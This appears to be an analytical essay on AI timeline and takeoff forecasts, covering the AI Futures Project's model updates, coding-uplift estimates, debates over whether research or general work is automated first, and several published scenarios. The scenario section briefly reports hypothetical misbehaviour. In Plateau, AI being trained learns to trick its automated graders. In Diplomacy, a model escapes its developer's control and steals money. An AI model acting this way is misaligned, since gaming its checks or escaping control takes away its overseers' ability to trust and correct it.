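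The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough". Using it also means the simulation can't test whether AI will master research before other work, because the gap between the two is an input. An AI that could do nearly every office job but had poor research taste would not appear in the model.

The test for TED-AI is more concrete than the one for superintelligence in the 2025 forecast. A system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after being brought back to the present and given three months to prepare with the resources of a large technology company. It doesn't have to do all these jobs at once, as long as it could do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI chips. Because the test measures what AI could do, a system could pass it years before employers replace anyone.

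### The longer takeoff

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of the automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy. These take longer to automate than software research, but he thought automating them could make a substantial difference after a year or so. He added that a company with abundant AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments.

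Lifland's adjusted median is therefore somewhere between one and three years, while the 2025 takeoff forecast had a median of about one year. Part of this difference comes from the new starting point, because an automated coder should arrive before a superhuman one. Measured from the superhuman coder in both models, the new takeoff is still slower at the median, though the new model gives a 38% chance that it will be at least as fast as the old median. (It is a coincidence that this is also the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity.)

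In the model, takeoff is more likely to be fast if it starts early. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the 2025 forecast, about twice the share for all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this link is real. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast if AI doesn't automate research until the late 2030s, because companies will own far more chips by then.

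Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year. His intuition was that events would follow "basically the same sequence" as in AI 2027 but take a year or two longer.

### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

The AI Futures Project broke down the shift from January 2027 to December 2031 as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay to the superhuman coder |
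|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the new one, ideas get harder to find, so the benefit fades. The new model also has a lower uplift from AI systems that come before the superhuman coder. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug that titotal found, and the other half comes from choosing a less optimistic curve.

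Only about 0.6 years of the total came from AI progress, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. The rest came mostly from the forecasters revising their views of how research works. The comparison uses the version of the old model in which time horizons accelerate. The version with a constant doubling time had put the superhuman coder in September 2028, and the shift from that date is about three and a quarter years.

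None of the four changes concerns whether coding or research taste comes first. Results from a simpler METR model suggest that the dates don't depend much on the order. That model treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill, and its median date for 99% automation of AI research is about 2032. METR (2026) concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. In the simpler model, at current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, AI companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035, even if AI never fully automates taste.

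This makes the dates more credible, but not the order of the milestones. If a model without separate milestones for coding and taste gives similar dates, the dates can't be evidence that coding will come first. METR's result also suggests that research could speed up enormously while people still make some of the decisions.

### April 2026: earlier dates again

Three months later, the forecasters moved their dates forward again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) changed his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought their medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. The AXRP interview with Lifland came out in August 2026, but the medians he gave in it predate this revision.

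The main reason was faster progress in coding. METR had released its revised time horizons, and new models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of these horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55.

Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or a little over six months at a constant doubling rate. His less direct evidence was that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than he did.

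All of this evidence concerns coding or commercial success. The forecast date for TED-AI moved forward mainly because the date for the automated coder did, not because anyone had measured an improvement in AI's research taste.

### August 2026: measuring the speed-up directly

In August, the AI Futures Project began relying less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. It now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. This is narrower than AI research uplift, which also covers the time spent choosing experiments and waiting for them.

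An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in roughly May 2028. The table shows how the wait changes with each input:

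| Kokotajlo's simple uplift model | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| His median inputs | 21 |
| Automated coder at an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |

The threshold matters much less here than it did for time horizons, where forecasters' requirements ranged from a month to centuries. But the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates of the uplift averaged 4.

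The growth rate is also based largely on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months, to allow for an unusually strong model in the later survey and for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

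A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether a speed-up can show that programmers are no longer needed. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old pace. Coding is then 20 times as fast, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. A reply said that AI is gradually taking over the work, so the speed-up is a reasonable indicator of how much is left. That is plausible if no part of the job is much harder to automate than the rest. The full model doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that AI eventually learns every coding task.

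The group added a third method, in which it extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue and guessed how high that revenue would be when coding is automated. Several readers trusted this method least, since a company can sell more of its product without getting closer to replacing programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, although the same people chose the inputs for each. The group acknowledged that it might have unintentionally favoured its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift inputs.

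Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. In an interview recorded in late July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo had put his median for full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The reader comments also include some of Kokotajlo's dates, copied from the model's website. With the uplift method, his medians were October 2027 for the automated coder and November 2028 for the superhuman researcher, a gap of about 13 months, compared with five in AI 2027. In his overall forecast, the medians were November 2028 for TED-AI and December 2028 for the superhuman researcher, and a reader asked why the researcher came second.

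Nobody in the thread explained the one-month difference between the SAR and TED-AI medians. Kokotajlo had sped up the later stages by hand, and he may have adjusted TED-AI without adjusting SAR to match. Both medians are so uncertain that the difference means little. But if the dates are right, he no longer expects AI to master research much before other expert work.

### How little the forecasters know about taste

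The step from coder to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and the forecasters have almost no direct measurements of it. For the December model, they assumed that AI would pass through the human range of taste at a similar speed to other tasks. Kokotajlo admitted that they were also choosing a time horizon and guessing how skilled an AI with that horizon would be at selecting experiments. In August, Halstead wrote that they were still not using taste as an indicator for their timelines.

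By then they had seen preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which was preparing a test of research taste. The results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised two of his estimates. His estimate of how fast taste improves rose from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of how much more the best researcher gets out of each experiment than the median one rose from 3.7 times to 4.

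These small changes matter because Lifland's *m* was already close to *β*. In the model, *m* is proportional to the rate of improvement and to the logarithm of the ratio between the best and median researchers. If the December result used his previous estimates and nothing else has changed, *m* rises from 0.248 to about 0.29, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%.

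Kokotajlo estimates 3 for the rate and 4 for the ratio. The same rough calculation gives an *m* of about 0.38, which is above *β*, so each of his doublings would be about 11% shorter than the last. Halstead's estimates also imply acceleration. Modest differences in two numbers, which the forecasters mostly had to guess, therefore lead them to disagree about whether taste alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

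Another change in August worked in the opposite direction, making very fast takeoffs less likely. Until then, the model had applied every improvement in algorithms immediately. A company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most of them, and the group now simulates that training. Halstead suspected that the model omits other steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of his simulations he required takeoff to last at least six months.

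### AI 2040: interrupting the sequence

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, as Scott Alexander also stresses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and it arrives in 2040.

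The default date of 2030 is a compromise between two forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is earlier than 2030, so he expects the whole sequence to be well advanced by then. Lifland's April median for the automated coder alone is mid-2030, which means he gives even odds that coding will still need people at that point.

The delay also changes what happens before superintelligence. In AI 2027, AI does only a quarter of the old remote jobs two months before superintelligence. In AI 2040, AI transforms ordinary work first, and superintelligence comes at the end of the 2030s. The world economy grows about 200-fold during that decade, or roughly 70% a year, despite strict limits on AI progress and robot production. The order depends partly on what governments allow, even if AI could reach superintelligence sooner.

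The AI Futures Project first simulated the training of new models while working on this plan. The simulation lets the group estimate how much a limit on compute would slow a takeoff, including one that starts after AI has automated coding. By then a company would have almost unlimited coding labour, but it would still need chips to run experiments and train each new model.

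## The case that general work is automated before AI research

In most of the forecasts so far, AI automates AI research before ordinary work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for the reverse in a 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter that presents its authors' views rather than those of the organisation as a whole. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to do a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it can do everything a researcher does. They expect this broad automation to accelerate economic growth, with research and development (R&D) contributing only a small part, and call the result a "general automation explosion".

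If general work is automated first, people see the takeoff coming. AI displaces workers in several disruptive waves, and public opinion shifts long before economic growth or scientific progress becomes explosive. In AI 2027, by contrast, people still do most ordinary jobs shortly before superintelligence arrives.

### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett start with US output per hour worked, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Government statisticians attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D, and by a separate estimate, public R&D added roughly another 0.2. R&D therefore explains about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

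The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the revenue from an AI that could do any job would come from outside research. Companies have less reason to use it for research because much of the benefit of a discovery goes to other firms. Even the figures of economists who credit research with far more of the growth in productivity than others do imply that 10% more research spending raises output by about 3%, compared with about 6% for 10% more labour.

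These figures are good evidence of where AI will create value, but weak evidence of what it will automate first. An AI company could earn most of its revenue from office work and still automate its own research before anything else. It also keeps more of the benefit of its research than most firms do, since it can keep a new algorithm secret and use it in its next model. Kokotajlo and Lifland find it plausible that most of AI's value will eventually come from outside R&D, but they think automated research would still produce enormous new capabilities in a short time. The historical share can't rule this out, because no economy has ever multiplied its research effort a thousandfold in a year.

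### The skills a researcher needs

The claim about skills bears more directly on the order. Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. They counted six, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and much of that work was also classified as requiring a physical presence or complicated use of a computer. They concluded that an AI with all these skills could already do most routine jobs.

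Medical science is an imperfect comparison for AI research, which involves no toxic materials or tissue samples. But both require people to finish long projects, coordinate with colleagues and keep track of a great deal of information. Office jobs need these skills too, so an AI that acquired them might become a capable researcher and a capable office worker at about the same time. That would undermine AI 2027's order, but it wouldn't mean that office work would be automated years before AI research.

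Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, but they still expect AI companies to automate it early because the companies have a strong incentive and easy access to data, and the work is purely cognitive. They add that coding was already one of the occupations most exposed to automation. A company that trains AI on its own code and experiments might produce a good AI researcher before anyone has trained a good estate agent, even if selling houses is easier.

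Erdil and Barnett write about the full automation of research. An AI that did most of the job might speed up progress well before then, but they doubt the speedup would be large, because software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating science.

### Compute and data as limits

Even fully automating AI research might not be enough for a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's earlier estimates put the chance at about even, assuming that research needs only researchers' effort. Erdil and Barnett think this assumption is probably wrong, because researchers also need data from experiments, which require compute. Among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both about three to four times a year.

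How much a shortage of chips would limit AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough thinking can make up for the shortage if the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 the shortage eventually caps progress. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, they write, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

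A standard formula from economics shows where such a ceiling comes from. Let *L* be research labour and *E* experiment compute, both measured relative to today, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of *σ*, research output is

(½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

If *σ* is 0.7 and the number of chips stays the same, 1,000 times as much labour produces only about 4.5 times as much research, and no amount of labour produces more than about 5 times as much. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, so 1,000 times as much labour produces about 32 times as much research, and research can grow without limit as labour increases.

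The elasticity of 0.7 is only an analogy, since Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research and accepted that the value there might be 1 or higher. The formula also leaves out research taste. If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that progress speeds up in proportion to how well experiments are chosen, better taste acts like a larger *E* and raises the ceiling. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same chips.

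### GATE and Davidson's model

Two economic models treat this feedback differently. Tom Davidson built the older one for *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

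Epoch AI later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which simulates AI and the world economy together. GATE uses Davidson's idea that AI can do a growing share of tasks as effective compute increases. Users choose how much compute full automation takes and how far below that point AI starts to have a significant effect. If they set that gap at five orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute automates another fifth of the tasks AI couldn't do at the start.

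The main difference is in what improves the software. Davidson's model lets better software feed directly into further research. In GATE, software improves because people spend money on it. If *S* is the efficiency of the software and *I* is spending on software research, then

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*.

Here *θ* and *λ* determine how much the spending achieves, and a positive *φ* means that further gains get harder. The AI's research ability doesn't appear in the equation. If AI became ten times as good at research overnight, software progress in GATE would stay the same until spending rose. AI can speed up software progress only through the whole economy, by automating more work, which raises output and provides extra income, some of which pays for research.

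GATE also slows software progress as efficiency approaches a maximum. Epoch AI's default maximum is 10,000 times today's efficiency, and Davidson's is a trillion times. A hundredfold gain covers half of the orders of magnitude between today's efficiency and Epoch AI's limit, so GATE cuts the growth rate by half. With a limit of a trillion, the same rule would cut it by only a sixth. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 "far too low".

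GATE's takeoff is slower than Davidson's largely because of these assumptions, so the result isn't independent evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view. GATE also doesn't test the order in which AI learns different jobs, because it places all labour tasks on one scale, without distinguishing office work from manual work, and treats research as a separate item of spending. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that neither model's creators claim to predict well what happens near or after full automation.

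### The dispute over r

Once AI does all the research, how fast it improves depends on what Davidson and the AI 2027 forecasters call *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes AI four times as good at research.

Progress accelerates without more chips only if *r* is above 1, just as *m* has to exceed *β* in the AI Futures Model. Each doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much research as the previous doubling, but AI does that research 2^*r* times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long.

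To see what this does to the wait for superintelligence, suppose it requires 1,000 times the research ability of the first AI that fully automates research. As in AI 2027, that first AI has an uplift of 25, and the field has done the equivalent of 15 years of human research. The total must then grow by a factor of *X* = 1,000^(1/*r*). If *r* and the supply of chips stay constant, this takes

(15/25) × (1 − *X*^(1 − *r*)) / (*r* − 1) years,

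or (15/25) × ln 1,000 years when *r* is exactly 1.

| *r* | Source of the value | Each doubling of total research, compared with the last | Growth in total research needed | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Implied by AI 2027 | One-eighth as long | 5.6 times | 2.4 months |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | Half as long | 32 times | 7 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson, later estimate | 13% shorter | About 320 times | 2.1 years |
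| 1 | Dividing line | The same | 1,000 times | 4.1 years |
| 0.8 | Example of a value below 1 | 15% longer | About 5,600 times | 14 years |

The thousandfold requirement is arbitrary, so the comparison between rows matters more than any single figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for this step add up to about five and a half months, because the uplift in their simulation rises only 80-fold. The 14-year wait in the bottom row is too long, since companies would buy many more chips in that time.

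The value of 4 for *r* comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that AI goes from median to best researcher as the total grows from 10 to 15 years of research, which is 0.58 of a doubling. They took the best researcher's work to be worth about five times the median researcher's, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.58 is about 4. If AI needed ten more years of research instead of five, *r* would be 2.3, close to Davidson's 2.

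Davidson's estimates rest on more data. He looked mainly at how much less compute new algorithms need to match old ones, then doubled the result to allow for abilities that the old algorithms never had. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. They would also ask how much compute the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AI of 2025, and they suspect that for some abilities no amount would be enough. Their analogy is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Their argument is a good reason to think that efficiency measurements understate progress, but it doesn't show that the right number is 4.

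Davidson's 2023 report gave a 65% chance that full automation would lead to a software explosion, in which effective compute would grow 100- to 1,000-fold in the median case. By 2025 he gave a 50% chance that full automation would fit three years of normal AI progress into one, which would still be a considerable acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland read Erdil and Barnett as putting *r* near or below 1 after allowing for experiments and data, and as expecting it to fall below 1 quickly if it starts higher.

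The gap between the two sides has narrowed since then. The ratio *m*/*β*, which is the equivalent of *r* for research taste alone, is about 0.8 with Lifland's median inputs from December 2025 and roughly 1.2 with Kokotajlo's from August 2026.

### How speed can change the order

A forecaster could combine a fast or a slow takeoff with either order, because the value of *r* concerns speed. If AI masters ordinary office work first and *r* is 2, the intelligence explosion would start in an economy that AI had already disrupted, but it would still take only months. If AI masters research first and *r* is 0.8, automated researchers would work for years without reaching superintelligence, and AI could spread through the rest of the economy in the meantime.

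Speed also affects which change people notice first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander divides the obstacles to a takeoff into bottlenecks on AI progress, such as compute, and bottlenecks on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are serious, AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get smarter again. The whole process takes decades. This scenario is close to the one in GATE.

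AI 2027 disputes that compute will bottleneck AI progress, arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Alexander says sceptics reply that this helps only once AI is already smarter than human researchers. He grants that the reply has some merit, but argues that even researchers of ordinary ability would gain something from thinking faster, and that many such small gains compound.

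In Alexander's view, the bottlenecks on automation remain, but AI reaches superintelligence before it runs into them, when the economy outside the data centre has barely changed. He also expects companies to release few new models during the intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their resources to speed it up. Most employers therefore could not use the latest AI, even if it could do every job they had.

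### New evidence on speed

A group of nine economists tried to measure the feedback in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- **Software progress per unit of research effort.** They set this at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year.
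- **The gain in AI capability from better software.** They estimate this at 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- **The gain in research effort from more capable AI.** They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated the value it would need. It is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities roughly 0.56. The economists think the staff's estimate is too high, so the true product is probably lower.

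But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. The calculation also covers a period when people still did much of the research, while *r* describes what happens after AI has taken over the research. So *r* could later exceed 1 even though the product is 0.56 today.

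The evidence on compute is also inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of them, Whitfill and Wu, tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute and got no clear answer. The group suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Another study they cite found that algorithms had improved by 2.5 times a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5 times in small ones. This supports Erdil and Barnett because it suggests that better algorithms help less without larger training runs. But companies may have concentrated on algorithms that suit large runs because they kept getting more chips.

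In a research note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model that also has a dividing line of 1, and suggests that the pace of progress alone can't show which side of the line AI is on. Progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and feedback can become strong enough to sustain an acceleration before anyone notices one.

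Cunningham and colleagues also show how general automation could contribute to an intelligence explosion. An AI company that sells more capable models earns more money and can buy more chips to build the next model. Unlike the feedback in GATE, this doesn't require the whole economy to grow first. It adds to the feedback from automated research, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone.

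### New evidence on the order

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They consider a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. AI might then improve very quickly at software, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but slowly at messier jobs. Part of AI research would be automated before general work, as in AI 2027, but this would not lead directly to superintelligence.

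Their data also suggest that by 2026 AI had changed the work of AI developers more than most other work. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. Meanwhile, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

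This counts against Erdil and Barnett's order for partial automation. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because employers can take years to adopt a tool that already works. It also does not settle their claim about the full automation of research, since AI could still replace a large share of office workers before an AI company can do without its researchers.

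## Scenarios in which automated coding does not lead straight to superintelligence

An AI company could automate nearly all its coding and still need people to decide what to research. In AI 2027 that stage lasts five months. Other scenario writers expect it to last for years, or never to end.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains the broadest set of alternatives. Its five scenarios, written for policymakers with a content cutoff of April 2025, differ mainly in whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and in whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Progress is fast in three scenarios (Take-off, Arms race and Diplomacy) and gradual in two (Big AI and Plateau). Each scenario has two possible endings.

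### Research automation as a yes-or-no question

To build the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI agents can make the entire AI research process at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them that way. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the think tank discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with outside experts.

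AI therefore may or may not automate research, however good it becomes at coding. A separate question is whether AI becomes an economically useful agent, one that can reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps from low- to average-paid jobs. AI could become such an agent without automating research, as it does in Big AI.

The threshold for automated research, a threefold speed-up, is fairly low. AI 2027 attributes a fourfold speed-up to its superhuman coder, so a company could meet the threshold while people still chose every experiment. Meeting it therefore doesn't establish that AI has research taste.

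The Centre for Future Generations assigned no probabilities to its five scenarios, so the fact that three are fast doesn't imply a 60% chance of fast progress. It also excluded some combinations by assumption. For example, it left out an arms race without automated research because it thought governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains from that research.

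### Take-off and Big AI

Take-off stays closest to AI 2027, while Big AI starts in much the same way and then goes elsewhere:

| | Take-off (fast) | Big AI (gradual) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | In February 2026, agents do in hours what took teams of engineers days | By early 2026, agents speed up engineering inside AI companies |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, three times in 2027 | 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 |
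| Choosing research | In 2027, agents generate and evaluate promising ideas | In 2028, agents still can't come up with promising hypotheses |
| Office work | Agents can fully automate a wide range of desk jobs by early 2028 | At the end of 2027, agents handle projects of several hours with frequent guidance |
| What follows | Nearly full research automation in summer 2028, superintelligent agents in early 2029, mass-produced robots by the end of 2029 | Modest economic growth and gradual job losses in 2028 |

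In Take-off, the coding agents double the pace of work on algorithms, but a shortage of computing power limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.5. Companies then train agents on complete records of past research to predict how experiments will turn out. Researchers come to trust these "high-taste" agents to help choose what to try. By September 2027, when a researcher suggests a new idea, the agent has often already tested it.

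In this scenario, superintelligence arrives nearly three years after the coding leap of February 2026. The gap in AI 2027 is nine months, but it is measured from a superhuman coder, which is a more advanced milestone. AI can also do many desk jobs months before it runs almost all AI research, whereas in AI 2027 the order is reversed.

In the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario, research stays with people partly because the agents lack good hypotheses. In one ending, the five biggest companies also lose interest in raw capability and concentrate on user engagement, revenue and putting AI into their products. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project assume instead that companies will have an incentive to keep pursuing capability. OpenAI's rapid shift of research compute to internal AI coding supports this assumption, at least for 2026. A company could still change its priorities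 if further research stopped being worthwhile.

To compare the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations projected scores on RE-Bench, a research engineering test also used in the AI 2027 forecasts. It started from 0.75 in 2024 and assumed gains of about 0.2 to 0.25 a year when progress is fast, and 0.05 to 0.1 when it is gradual. After four years, the fast scores would be 1.55 to 1.75, close to the 1.7 at which the Centre expects the test to stop being informative. The gradual scores would be 0.95 to 1.15.

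These projections illustrate the scenarios but are not evidence for them. RE-Bench is also a poor way to tell the two scenarios apart, because it gives the AI a problem and a score to improve. An agent could do very well on it and still be unable to choose which problem to work on next.

### Bad tests, treaties and war

The Plateau scenario challenges AI 2027 most directly. In Plateau, software teams routinely use coding agents by mid-2026, and AI companies use them to build "verifiers", programs that grade an AI's work during training. AI 2027 relies on the same step, since OpenBrain uses automated coding to build the exercises that teach Agent-3 research taste. In Plateau, the step mostly fails because every field needs its own verifier and the AI being trained often learns to trick the verifier instead of doing the task. Verifiers written by AI are especially easy to trick.

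Automated coding can produce any number of training exercises, but they help only if a high score means good work. In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations adds two more obstacles: a shortage of high-quality data and investors who lose patience. In early 2027, the leading company bets on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending, the resulting model is only modestly better. In the other, agents become reliable over much longer tasks, but outsiders strip the safeguards from a rival's freely available model, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

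In Diplomacy, AI keeps improving and governments decide how far companies may use it. A model escapes its developer's control in late 2027 and steals about $140,000, which makes AI safety an urgent diplomatic matter. In one ending, from about 2029, superhuman coders have the research intuition of junior scientists. Companies soon have millions of automated researchers, but there is no intelligence explosion. An international treaty limits how capable a licensed company's models may be, and member countries vote each year on whether to raise the limit.

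In the other ending, AI matches the research intuition of specialised scientists in mid-2031. The leading company has enough chips to run tens of thousands of these agents at about 50 times human speed. An agreement between the United States and China prevents their wide release, and the US government at first allows only a small number of them to work on approved projects.

Arms race describes a less orderly interruption. By early 2028, AI writes most of the software in a secret American project, while people mainly supply ideas and manage the work. Projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, and China's president decides that he can't wait. China then either invades Taiwan, in a war that destroys chip factories and hits data centres, or blockades it and forces a truce that pauses some military AI programmes. Either move may prevent the intelligence explosion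 that China was reacting to.

The Centre for Future Generations explains coding's early lead in the usual way, by noting that code is easy to check. It assumes the later obstacles, and lists those assumptions at the start of each scenario. It has good grounds for taking these obstacles seriously, but the dates and the choice of which obstacle proves decisive are storytelling choices.

### A History of the Future: plenty of code, too little judgment

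The blogger L Rudolf L wrote one long storyline instead of a set of branches. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) features real companies, but its events and figures are invented. AI's skills develop very unevenly:

| Skill | Progress in the story | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Looks solved by 2026 | Digital, valuable, with ample data and quick feedback |
| Mathematics | By 2027, AI does the theoretical part of almost any science project | A computer can check a proof |
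| Office work | In 2027, a new model does much of it without frequent correction | Greater reliability on long tasks |
| AI research | Superhuman in 2028, except in research taste | Experiments are expensive, and taste needs long training |
| Robotics | The first household robots arrive in 2029 | Robots need data from the physical world |

Persuasion and writing also lag. AI matches people at persuasion in short text chats by 2025 but is bad at building a relationship over months. Its prose stays mediocre for years, and in 2029 its fiction is still worse than Dostoevsky's, though only the most discerning readers can tell the difference.

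In this scenario, AI becomes able to do ordinary work before it can do AI research, as Erdil and Barnett expect. By the end of 2025, AI is technically able to do most legal work and hold remote doctor's appointments. Laws and slow institutions keep people in those jobs, so the economy changes much later than AI's abilities do.

Automated coding speeds up AI research at first. In the story, Anthropic estimates that AI made its staff 5–10% more productive in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 60% by mid-2026. In 2027, the company trains a model that is almost a complete AI researcher and engineer, and a year later it has systems that are superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research.

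There is still no sudden jump to superintelligence. The new systems have to wait for experiments that use a lot of compute, and they are vastly better than people at any short task but not in research taste. L Rudolf L expects their taste to improve through training on much longer tasks and through a growing body of knowledge that AI copies pass on to each other about which methods work. In the story, both are slow and expensive, and neither is certain to succeed.

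Cheap code also weakens the market for more capable AI. In 2026, businesses use it to automate routine digital work by linking AI models in fixed sequences of steps. When more independent agents arrive in 2027, much of the work they could have done is already automated, which might reduce the revenue available for chips and experiments. The smaller market would matter less to a company that wanted the agents for its own research.

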